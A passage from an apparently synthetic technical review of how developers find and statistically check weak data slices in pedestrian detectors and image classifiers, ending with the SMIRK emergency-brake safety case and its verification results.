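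The corrected rates are less reliable than the ranking. On average they differ by about 10 percentage points from the rates based on human labels, compared with 16 points for the uncorrected rates. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it, and the correction overestimates the error rate for six of the seven slices. But it underestimates the rate by 8 points for women with hats, the slice with the highest true error rate. An assessor should therefore not accept a corrected rate as a cautious upper limit.

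### Searching without a list of attributes

Other slice discovery methods start from the pictures and look for a description afterwards. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of them on CelebA.

DOMINO uses CLIP's embedding of each picture to look for clusters of similar pictures with frequent errors. Its top slice held 11,726 pictures with an error rate of 62%, and contained 64% of all the classifier's errors. One of the automatic descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". A slice that contains most of the test set's errors is close to the trivial slice of all the errors, and the description would not help anyone collect new training data.

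Spotlight searches the numbers that the tested network computes in its final layers. Its top slice had 4,050 pictures and an error rate of 92%, much higher than that of any hat slice, but Spotlight doesn't describe what the pictures in a slice have in common. People have to look at the pictures and guess, which the researchers found hard.

SVM-FD trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate the network's errors from its successes using CLIP embeddings. It then uses the direction that separates them to choose a sentence describing the slice. The slice it found had 2,642 pictures and an error rate of 43%. Its description, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", is correct but leaves out the second attribute in each of the worst slices.

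The study also measured the overlap between these slices and the five worst hat slices under the human labels, dividing the number of pictures two slices share by the total number in either. The results lay between 0.11 and 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. This comparison favours the Systematic Weakness Detector, because the human-label slices come from SliceLine and the same list of attributes. Spotlight's slice could be a real weakness that none of the attributes describes. The lack of a description is still a serious problem for a safety argument, because engineers cannot restrict an ODD or specify a radar on the basis of 4,050 unexplained pictures. But an assessor could reasonably ask for both kinds of search, and treat a large unexplained cluster of errors as a sign that the attribute list is incomplete.

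Newer methods try to combine the two. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about what makes objects hard to detect, uses a vision-language model to find the image regions that fit each hypothesis, and then tests the error rates statistically. It works on single objects within an image, which is necessary for a pedestrian detector, and can describe an object's surroundings as well as the object. The next section examines how far these tools can be trusted to find weaknesses that researchers have planted.

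### Pedestrians on roads and railways

For the safety-related tests, Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the Systematic Weakness Detector to three networks that find pedestrians. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around them in driving images from BDD100k. SETR labels the pixels of street scenes from Cityscapes. Panoptic-FCN, which an industrial partner trained, labels the pixels of railway scenes from RailSem19. An object counts as an error when the network's box or outline overlaps too little with the correct one. The table gives the worst and the largest of the top five slices for each network, with corrected error rates. The averages are calculated from the differences that the study reports.

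| Network and images | Average error | Worst slice | Largest slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | not blurry, occluded: 319 people, 22.1% | not blurry: 773 people, 12.6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin: 690 people, 10.5% | dark skin: 997 people, 5.9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | young, dark skin: 173 people, 100% | young: 541 people, 86.6% |

At least some of the Cityscapes and RailSem19 images had also been used to train the networks, so the networks' error rates on new images are probably higher.

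The 100% in the last row is apparently a capped value and does not mean that the network failed on every young person with dark skin. The study puts this slice 46 percentage points above the average of 64%, so the formula seems to have returned an impossible 110%. In the earlier example, with precisions of 0.70 and 0.95, the formula gives 114% if the observed error rates are 80% inside the labelled slice and 6% outside. At most 70% of the labelled objects are true members, and the network should rarely fail on the rest, so an observed 80% is higher than the assumptions allow. Either a precision estimate is wrong, the observed rates are off by chance, or the objects that CLIP wrongly put into the slice are also difficult for the network.

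The formula also magnifies small errors for pairs of attributes. On the railway images, the estimated precision was 0.42 for "young", 0.97 for "adult", 0.56 for "dark" skin and 0.89 for "white". Under the study's rule for combining these values, changing the labelled pair's observed error rate by 1 percentage point changes the corrected rate by almost 5. The assessor should treat a corrected rate of 100% as a failed consistency check. The slice may well be weak and is worth a closer look, but its error rate is unknown.

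Each label's precision is an estimate from 60 pictures that a person checked. If 42 of 60 labels are right, the estimate is 0.70, with a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.80. In the worked example, the corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 36% to about 49%. The correction is even less certain when the labels are less accurate. All five top slices for BDD100k contain the label "not blurry", which was right only 48% of the time in the sample. The label "blurry" was right 71% of the time, so the denominator is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and the correction multiplies the observed gap by more than five. The published figures imply that the network's error rate was only about 2 points higher on the pictures labelled "not blurry" than on the others. It is also odd that a detector would do worse on sharp pictures than on blurry ones. The occlusion half of the worst slice's description is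 more reliable, because those labels came with the data set.

Labelling the pictures by hand would remedy this with little work. The sizes and percentages in the study imply that the BDD100k test used only about 2,240 pedestrians. At ten seconds per picture, one person could label all of them for one attribute in a little over six hours, and the developers could then measure the error rate directly. In a safety argument, the automatic search is best used to choose which attributes to label by hand, and the hand-labelled result can then serve as the evidence.

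### People and errors outside the search

The BDD100k test used so few pedestrians partly because the researchers removed those who took up only a small area of the image. They give three reasons: neither CLIP nor a person can reliably label a tiny, coarse picture; small pedestrians are usually far away, so they matter less for braking; and size is so strongly linked to errors that it would push every other attribute out of the ranking.

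The first reason is sound, but it means that the method cannot judge these people, not that they are safe. The second fits the view in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which compares 44 detectors and argues that a missed person directly in front of the car matters more than one in a distant crowd. However, a small image area does not reliably indicate distance, because a child, or somebody mostly hidden by a parked van, also takes up few pixels at close range. On a railway, people who appear small may even matter more, because a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 390 metres to stop and so has to detect people while they are still small in the image.

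The third reason amounts to setting aside a known weakness to look for others. That is sensible for research, but a safety argument has to deal with small pedestrians somewhere. The assessor should ask how many there are, what the network's error rate on them is at each distance, and by what distance the vehicle must have detected them.

The search also covers only missed or badly outlined pedestrians. It leaves out false alarms, such as a detector reporting a person in a road sign, because the attribute list would then have to describe nearly everything else that can appear in a scene. An argument about the hazard of unnecessary hard braking therefore needs other evidence.

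Finally, the study looks at no more than two attributes at once. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people on average, but 30% of a group of 100 who are half hidden, in dark clothes and in the rain. If each pair of these attributes is shared by 4,000 people, including those 100, and the detector misses 2% of the other 3,900, the miss rate for each pair is 2.7%. The study ignores slices with a miss rate below 1.5 times the average, here 3%, so it would not find the group of 100. SliceLine can search three attributes at a time, but the slices become small and the label errors multiply.

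Generated pictures can make up for the shortage of real ones in small slices. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) describes PromptAttack, which uses a text-to-image model to produce pictures for combinations of conditions from an ODD, so that rare combinations get about as many pictures as common ones. Somebody then has to show that the network's errors on generated pictures also occur on real ones.

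### When the name of a slice is not the cause

A correctly labelled slice with a reliable error rate can still mislead the people who have to repair the network. Suppose that a detector's results for children and adults look like this:

| | Half hidden | In plain view | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60 of 300 missed | 1 of 100 missed | 15.25% |
| Adults | 80 of 400 missed | 36 of 3,600 missed | 2.9% |

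A search over age alone identifies children as a weak slice, with a miss rate five times that of adults. But the detector misses 20% of half-hidden people and 1% of people in plain view, whatever their age. Visibility is a confounder because it affects the miss rate and differs between the two groups. Most of the children in the test were half hidden. If the developers bought 5,000 pictures of children in playgrounds and retrained the network, it might still miss half-hidden children, because the new pictures would show children in plain view, whom the detector already finds 99% of the time.

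Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, propose a test based on the question of how the network would have done on a similar person without the attribute. For each member x of the smaller group, the algorithm finds the member y of the other group that is most like x in every other recorded respect. It throws away pairs that are too dissimilar and averages the difference in performance over the rest:

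matched gap = average of [P(x) − P(y)] over the remaining pairs,

where P is the network's score on a person. The raw gap is simply the difference between the two groups' averages. If the matched gap is much smaller than the raw one, the attribute is probably not the cause. In the example, each half-hidden child gets a half-hidden adult as a partner and each visible child a visible adult, so the raw gap of about 12 points shrinks to zero.

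### Figures 9 and 23

The researchers tried this on images from CARLA, a driving simulator that records where each pedestrian is and how much of the person is visible. They trained DeepLabv3+, a network that labels pixels, on 7,394 images from one simulated town. They scored each of 24,424 pedestrians by the IoU between the network's outline and the correct one. CARLA builds its pedestrians from numbered 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23. The algorithm matched each of these two with the four best figures, using distance, visibility, pixel count, and the bounding box's area and horizontal position.

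| Compared with | Figure 9, raw gap | Figure 9, matched gap | Figure 23, raw gap | Figure 23, matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Figures 9 and 23 look equally weak by their raw gaps. Matching almost removes figure 9's gap, except in the comparison with figure 8, where about a third of it remains. Figure 23's gap grows in every comparison, which suggests that this figure happened to appear in slightly easier situations than the others and that the raw numbers understated its weakness.

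A developer who had trusted the raw gaps would have added training pictures of both figures. The extra pictures of figure 9 would probably not have helped, because the training data already contained about as many examples of it as of figures 4 and 24, on which the network did well.

The pictures left unmatched help to find the real cause. The algorithm matched pictures of figure 9 with similar pictures of figure 4. The chosen pictures of figure 4 had an average IoU of 0.41, and the rest had 0.60. So the network also does badly on figure 4 in the situations where figure 9 usually appears. Developers can compare the two groups to see which circumstances differ, which is less work than searching the whole data set.

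### How far the matching can show a cause

Matching can only account for recorded features, and the five used here leave out lighting, background and pose, any of which could differ between figures. Before comparing figures, the researchers checked that similar pedestrians tend to get similar scores. The difference in IoU between two randomly chosen pedestrians had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Pairing pedestrians by one feature reduced this by up to 13%, and each additional feature helped less. Most of the variation in the network's performance therefore comes from something other than the matched features. A consistent gap of 0.22 over many pairs is still informative, but the study gives no confidence intervals for it, and a single pair provides almost no evidence.

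Matching on too many features can also hide a real cause. Suppose figure 9 were a child. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and if the detector misses children because they are small, being a child causes the misses. But the algorithm matches on the number of pixels and the area of the box, so it would compare the child with adults who appear equally small. The network would do badly on them too, and the algorithm would conclude that being a child is not the cause. Before accepting such a result, an assessor should ask whether any matched feature is a consequence of the attribute under test.

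The study's scores are further from a safety requirement than the CelebA or road results. The researchers left out every pedestrian with an IoU of zero, so the analysis excludes people the network missed completely. It also appears to use the network's performance on its training images. The researchers did not retrain the network with more pictures of figure 23, which would have been the most direct test of their diagnosis. Matching makes the figure a likely cause, but it doesn't show whether the problem is the figure's clothes, shape or rarity in the training data. Rarity alone is an incomplete explanation, because the network did well on figure 8, which was much rarer in the training data than figure 9.

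In a simulator, developers can also change one thing and keep the rest the same. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a test in which a pedestrian was moved around a CARLA scene. The network did better when the pedestrian was closer, as expected, but the results were not symmetric, so something besides distance affected them. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) compares an adult with a child while weather, walking speed, location and clothing stay the same, and reports that the system failed systematically on children. Because everything else was fixed, this is stronger evidence about cause than matching can give, though only for the simulated scenes. The researchers who used matching chose it because rendering a new scene for every comparison would take too much computing time.

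Drenkow (2026) uses a causal model of how images degrade to estimate how much each factor affects a network's accuracy, and finds that average accuracy is a poor guide to which factor does the most damage. *CB-SLICE* (2026) separates slices in which a model gets a concept wrong, such as failing to recognise a hat, from slices in which it recognises each concept but the concepts rarely appear together. Developers would need better examples of hats to fix the first problem and more examples of the combination to fix the second.

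### Do the findings hold for newer networks?

The networks in both studies are old by 2026 standards. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, although the tested version has image-processing layers from 2022. DeepLabv3+ dates from 2018, and SETR and Panoptic-FCN from 2021. Readers should not expect a current system to have the same weak slices. In a PromptAttack example reported in ICCV Daily (2023), VGG16, an early image classifier, mistook 25% of the pictures of small orange minivans in front of a snowy forest for snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B, a later network, got 99% of the same pictures right. A list of weak slices applies only to the network it was measured on, so developers have to search again after an update.

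Newer networks also have systematic weaknesses. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, searched for describable failures in vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. The driving models they tested judged the positions of objects poorly and overlooked major obstructions, which led to crashes in simulation. A search over the age, clothing and skin colour of pedestrians would probably not find these failures. Developers who reuse an older detector's attribute list therefore need to check whether it covers the ways the new model fails.

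## Can the search for weak slices be trusted? Tests of the tools

A search tool can miss a real weakness or report one that doesn't exist. On ordinary data, nobody knows how often either happens, because nobody has a complete list of the network's weaknesses to compare with the tool's output. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces one such tool, notes that weak slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate its methods. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes the same difficulty for medical images. Researchers therefore plant weaknesses in a network on purpose and count how many each tool finds.

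### Planted weaknesses

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks to decide whether simple generated pictures of coloured shapes contained a square. To plant a weakness, they chose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and mislabelled every training picture that had it. The trained networks were right on about 99% of the pictures outside the planted slices and almost never right inside them, so the researchers knew each network's weaknesses completely.

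They made 100 such set-ups, each with one to three planted slices, and ran four tools on them: Domino and Spotlight from the previous section, an older tool called Barlow, and the researchers' own tool, PlaneSpot. Each tool could return ten slices. A returned slice matched a planted slice if at least 80% of its pictures came from that planted slice. A tool had discovered a planted slice if the returned slices that matched it together contained at least 80% of its pictures.

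The team then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The planted slices were groups like "zebras" or "elephants with people". Planting is less reliable in photographs, and only 65 of 90 networks learned all the intended weaknesses. The researchers also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Tool | Planted slices discovered, shapes | Returned slices that matched nothing, shapes | Planted slices discovered, photographs |
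|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best tool missed about half of the planted weaknesses in photographs, despite the looser thresholds. The table omits false alarms for photographs because those networks probably also had natural weaknesses, and a returned slice that matched no planted weakness might have been a natural one.

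The tools did worse when a network had several weaknesses, partly because they tended to merge two into one slice. Most also did worse on narrowly defined weaknesses, which are rarer in the data. This is a problem for a safety argument because developers are most likely to have overlooked rare combinations of conditions themselves. The choice of settings also affected whether Spotlight found broad or narrow weaknesses, even between two settings with nearly the same average result. The researchers tuned each tool on set-ups whose weaknesses they knew, which a developer with a real network cannot do.

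Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. The networks in the shapes experiment failed on nearly every picture in a planted slice, whereas the detector in the first section misses 20% of half-hidden pedestrians. Plumb and colleagues also leave open whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

### Other tests, other winners

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) report far better results in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a wrongly configured camera, in six applications that included drowsiness detection and spotting a child left in a car. They then tried 99 combinations of methods for clustering the failures. The best combination captured 96.7% of the causes on average, and still worked when a cause accounted for less than 10% of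 the failures.

That task is easier, because the software receives only pictures on which the network has failed and sorts them by cause. It doesn't have to establish that the network fails unusually often under some condition. A child seat may appear in 30% of the failures only because it appears in 30% of all the pictures. The 96.7% is also the result for the best of 99 combinations on these six applications, and that combination may do less well on others.

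The ranking of the tools is also unstable. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares four of them on 886 public test settings, and PlaneSpot usually comes last. Plumb and colleagues say this benchmark plants only one weakness in each network, which may partly explain the result. In their own tests on photographs, Domino also beat PlaneSpot when a network had a single, broadly defined weakness.

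Results for the same tool on the same collection can differ too. Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so networks tend to fail on the exceptions. Researchers score a tool by the share of its top ten pictures that belong to the known weak group. Domino scores 1.00 in *GH-ESD* and 0.53 in *CB-SLICE*. *CB-SLICE* took its search data from the training set, where the exceptions are rare, instead of the official validation set, and this may explain some of the gap. In that test, the known weak groups made up on average only 5% of Domino's matching slices. A developer who looked at the top ten pictures might have guessed the weakness correctly, but the error rate of the whole slice would have been nearly useless.

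*GH-ESD* also provides a benchmark for object detectors. Three researchers studied the errors of real detectors and defined 21 weak slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling examples for these and a matching set for segmentation. The GH-ESD tool recovered 90% of the researchers' slices, and 74% of the 102 slices it returned were relevant. HiBug2 recovered 71%, but only 36% of its 3,666 slices were relevant, so an engineer would have to read through about 2,300 irrelevant ones. Both tools' figures are probably too high. The language model that decided which slices matched was the same one that GH-ESD uses to propose slices. The benchmark also replaces every error outside the researchers' slices with the correct answer, so the tools were not tested on the scattered errors of a real test set.

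In all four of these comparisons of rival tools, the tool built by the paper's own team performed best. People know best how to set up their own software, so this need not be bad faith. But it means that developers have to measure a tool's detection rate on their own kind of network and data, and can't copy a published rate into a safety argument.

### From a group of pictures to a description

Tools like Spotlight rely on people to describe the slices they return. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on a network that recognises objects in COCO photographs and took each tool's top four slices for each of five objects, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. They added 20 slices of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 slices,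 with 20 pictures per slice, and described a group on which they thought the network did badly. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for pictures that fitted each description, whether or not the network had failed on them. They called a description correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. For 44 descriptions, they could not find the required 15 matching pictures. Of the other 136, 70 (51%) were correct.

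People reached a correct conclusion 73% of the time with Domino's slices, 49% with slices from PlaneSpot, the best tool at recovering planted weaknesses, and 35% with the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable. Student descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the testable descriptions from the two tools. The students also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 slices from the tools, and for 12 slices they gave three different ones.

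Attaoui and colleagues, by contrast, cite their earlier study, in which analysts needed only five pictures per cluster to identify the cause of the failures. The two results are compatible, because seeing what some failed pictures share is easier than predicting that the network will fail on others like them. Safety engineers who know the ODD might do better than students, especially if they could call up more pictures to check an idea, as several students asked to do. But the 44 untested descriptions presumably include the rarest groups, so an assessor can learn little about those from the 51%.

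### Why a slice looks worse than it is

Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a search can mislead. Suppose a network recognises 90% of the pictures of zebras with people. A tool that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and a developer who sees zebras with people in every picture will conclude that the network always fails on such pictures. The remedy is to collect all the pictures that fit the description, including those the network got right.

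A tool can produce the same effect by using the network's output to form its groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) grouped chest X-rays partly by a classifier's predictions of an enlarged heart. In the worst group, the classifier flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the others. Grouping X-rays that the classifier had called positive produces such a result almost automatically. The group's accuracy of 61% is then roughly the share of its X-rays that actually showed an enlarged heart.

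Developers can also bias the test set before any search begins. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) proposed adding test pictures that lower the network's measured performance, and tried this on stop signs and railway tracks. This is a sensible way to uncover defects, but the error rate on a test set enriched with failures no longer estimates the error rate in use.

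Chance alone exaggerates weaknesses even when labels define the slices and nobody has looked at the errors. The artificial table that Gannamaneni and colleagues used has nine two-valued attributes, which define 18 slices with one attribute (9 × 2) and 144 with two (36 × 4), or 162 in total. If no slice were weak and developers tested each one at the 5% significance level, they would still expect to flag about eight (0.05 × 162). Adding combinations of three attributes raises the total to 834 slices and the expected false alarms to about 42.

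The worst slice will also look much worse than it is. Suppose that a detector misses 2% of people in every slice, and that each of the 162 slices contains 100 people. Each slice would then have two misses on average. If the slices were independent, the worst would most likely have six or seven, about three times the true rate. On fresh data, that slice's miss rate would fall back to around 2%. Real slices overlap, which changes the exact figures, but the worst slice's miss rate would still be overestimated.

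Picking out the worst slice also exaggerates the miss rate when the slices are truly weak. If ten slices of 100 people each have a true miss rate of 10%, the highest measured rate among them will be about 15% on average. Developers who then retrain the network and test again may see that slice's rate drop to 10% and credit the retraining, even though the true rate has not changed.

Statistical corrections can reduce the false alarms. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of slices, so each of the 162 slices would count as weak only if its p-value were at most 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. This makes a false alarm unlikely but also misses moderate weaknesses. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the slices from smallest to largest p-value, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/162, and keeps the first k slices.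 In the standard case, at most about 5% of the slices it keeps will be false alarms on average. A variant of GH-ESD's statistical check remained stable under this correction.

The slices that survive either correction still have exaggerated miss rates. To remove the exaggeration, developers need data that the search didn't use. They can split the test set, search one half, write down a description of each suspicious slice, and measure the miss rate on everyone in the other half who fits the description. All the pictures from one drive should go into the same half, or the second half will contain near-copies of pictures in the first. If the search finds 15 suspicious slices, developers need to correct for only 15 tests in the second half, instead of 162.

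Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for confirming a weak slice. Of the 500 half-hidden pedestrians in the first section, about 250 would remain, and a miss rate of 20% would have a 95% interval from about 16% to 25% instead of 17% to 24%. The loss of precision is small for a slice of this size but serious for a slice of 40 people.

### How many tests a slice needs

A slice may show no failures only because it contains few tests. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 300 gives p ≈ 0.01. So if 300 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper bound at this confidence level is about 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure.

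Detecting 59 people without a miss would be enough for the 5% limit in the emergency brake's safety argument. But a detector with a true miss rate of 2% would detect all 59 only 30% of the time. Developers who want a good detector to pass need a larger sample and a rule that allows some misses.

These bounds apply to one slice at a time. With Bonferroni's correction, developers would need about 800 tests without a failure in each of the 162 slices to claim with 95% confidence that all of them have failure rates below 1%. The number of combinations of conditions soon outgrows any test set. Nine two-valued attributes have 512 full combinations, so testing 300 people in each would require 153,600 people, even if every combination were equally common. The tests also have to be independent, and 300 video frames of the same ten pedestrians are closer to ten tests than to 300.

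### Checking the model that writes the labels

Many searches now rely on a vision-language model to label the pictures, which makes the model part of the evidence. Developers should first qualify the model, which means showing that it is accurate enough for this job. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this and notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little concrete guidance on such models. The paper covers models that help a car perceive traffic, but the same test suits a labelling tool.

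They asked three models to list the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in 1,000 driving images and compared the lists with human labels.

| Model | Images with a perfect list | Invented objects | Overlooked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

A perfect list is a strict standard, because the model has to count the cars correctly and leave out people on the pavement. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But all three missed far more objects than they invented, which matters because a search cannot place a missed person in any slice.

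Developers who check only the labels the model gave will not notice this. Suppose a model correctly labels 300 of 500 half-hidden pedestrians as half hidden and labels nobody else that way. The 200 it leaves unlabelled are the most thoroughly hidden, and they account for 70 of the detector's 100 misses among the 500. The labelled slice then has a miss rate of 10% (30 of 300), while the true rate for half-hidden pedestrians is 20%. To qualify the model, developers also have to check a sample of the pictures it did not label as half hidden.

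Letting models check themselves was not a substitute. In a second test, LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the first description agreed with the others. GPT-4o accepted only 5 of the 310 answers that the researchers counted as wrong, but also only 57 of the 690 they counted as correct. The two tests evidently used different standards of correctness, since 690 correct answers are hard to reconcile with LLaVA's 78 perfect lists.

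The human labels also need scrutiny. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report perfect agreement between their two annotators, but each annotator labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half, which is weaker evidence than two independent sets of labels. They also used only daytime images from one city, so passing this test does not qualify a model to label people at night, when a search for weak slices is most needed. Models that describe slices in words can fail too. Domino's method explained one slice of women's faces in *CB-SLICE* as "man".

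### What an unsuccessful search shows

By itself, the statement "we searched and found no further weakness" in a safety argument shows only that, among the slices the search could form and had enough data to judge, none stood out clearly from the average. The record should therefore separate slices where the network did well from slices with too few examples to judge. GH-ESD, for instance, had too few examples of cars severely hidden by trees to reach a conclusion about them.

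The value of an empty search as evidence depends on how often the tool finds a weakness when there is one. Suppose an assessor thinks a network has a 50% chance of having one further serious weakness, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool's detection rate is d, the probability that the weakness exists after an empty search is (1 − d)/(2 − d). With PlaneSpot's 88% detection rate on shapes, the probability falls from 50% to 11%. With its 48% on photographs, it falls to 34%, and with Barlow's 9%, only to 48%. Without a measured detection rate, the assessor can't tell how far the probability has fallen.

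Developers can measure a search's detection rate by planting weaknesses of their own, using the same architecture, data, labels and settings as in the real search. The planted slices should be as small and as mild as the weaknesses that matter for safety. Suppose the search finds 12 of 20 planted slices, a detection rate of 60%, and also finds 6 natural ones. If natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 10 natural weaknesses in all, and the search has missed about 4. With only 20 planted slices, the detection rate could be from 39% to 78%, so the total number of natural weaknesses could be between about 8 and 16.

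This estimate depends on what counts as one weakness. *HiBug2* reports that repairing one slice also improved the network on overlapping slices, so several slices may share one cause. Planting weaknesses also requires retraining, so the developers measure the search on a retrained version of the network rather than the one in the safety argument.

Some weaknesses may go undetected however carefully developers tune the search. Tools like PlaneSpot group pictures by the network's internal representation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this representation often suppresses the irregularities that make a network fail, so clustering cannot reveal them. Running the same kind of tool again would add little, but a search based on labels from the ODD or on properties of the image itself has a better chance of finding what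 the first one missed. *GH-ESD* adds that no search can reveal a failure that the test data barely contain, and that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

Sahu and Carlan accept that any such process will leave many inputs untested, with no guarantee of how the system will behave on them. They therefore add a runtime monitor that restricts the network's output on unfamiliar inputs. They also suggest using the failures that get past the monitor in operation to measure the remaining risk and to build the next test set.

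## SMIRK: a complete public safety case for an emergency brake

The searches described so far look for weak slices in an existing network. Developers can also name the slices before testing and report a result for each one. A Swedish project did this for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component. The code, the test reports and 185 GB of images are also public, so anyone can check the claims against the numbers.

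When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time until the car would hit it. If this is under four seconds, a small object detector called YOLOv5s looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks that the object resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

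The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on a single-lane country road between green fields. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method the University of York published in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its stages. The team works through them alongside development and may have to return to an earlier one.

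| Stage | What the developers have to show | Main documents in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall on the component | Descriptions of the system, the component and the ODD |
| 2. Requirements | The limits set for the network capture those requirements | Performance and robustness requirements, record of a formal review |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, three separate data sets, generation log |
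| 4. Learning | The network and the way it was trained are suitable | The network, development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its limits on data that its developers never used | Independent test results and log |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets them inside the whole system | Driving scenarios, test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN template with blanks. The top claim of the first pattern is that "{ML component}" satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. SMIRK's developers put their pedestrian recognition component in the blank and attached the documents the pattern requires. The full set has 34 documents.

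### From a missed pedestrian to a 7% limit

SMIRK's system-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified two ways it could violate this requirement. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else (ghost braking), which can kill too and which the driver cannot counteract.

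The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision drops below four seconds, but the performance requirement beneath this one allows a miss rate of up to 7% within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues adapted that limit from an earlier study. They took another requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in trials that it worked for SMIRK.

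Neither number is derived from an acceptable collision rate. Paterson and colleagues outline such a derivation for a stop-sign detector. It starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and works down to a rate per image, much like the earlier calculation for half-hidden pedestrians. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also works down from a safety objective for the whole system, in this case a warning system for taxiing aircraft. Without such a derivation, meeting SMIRK's 7% limit shows only that the network meets the target its developers set.

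The safety case links the 7% limit to a single data requirement, that the images represent every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The simulator has eight suitable figures. A script ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman. They kept another man and woman for internal tests, and a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network ran the verification.

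This split is a hard test, because the network was trained without images of children or construction workers. It also means that the training data alone do not represent every type of pedestrian, although the claim of sufficient data in the AMLAS pattern covers all three sets.

### Results for the whole verification set

The verification set has 208,884 images. The table gives the results for four of the performance requirements, first for the network alone and then with the anomaly detector switched on, as in the finished component.

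| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

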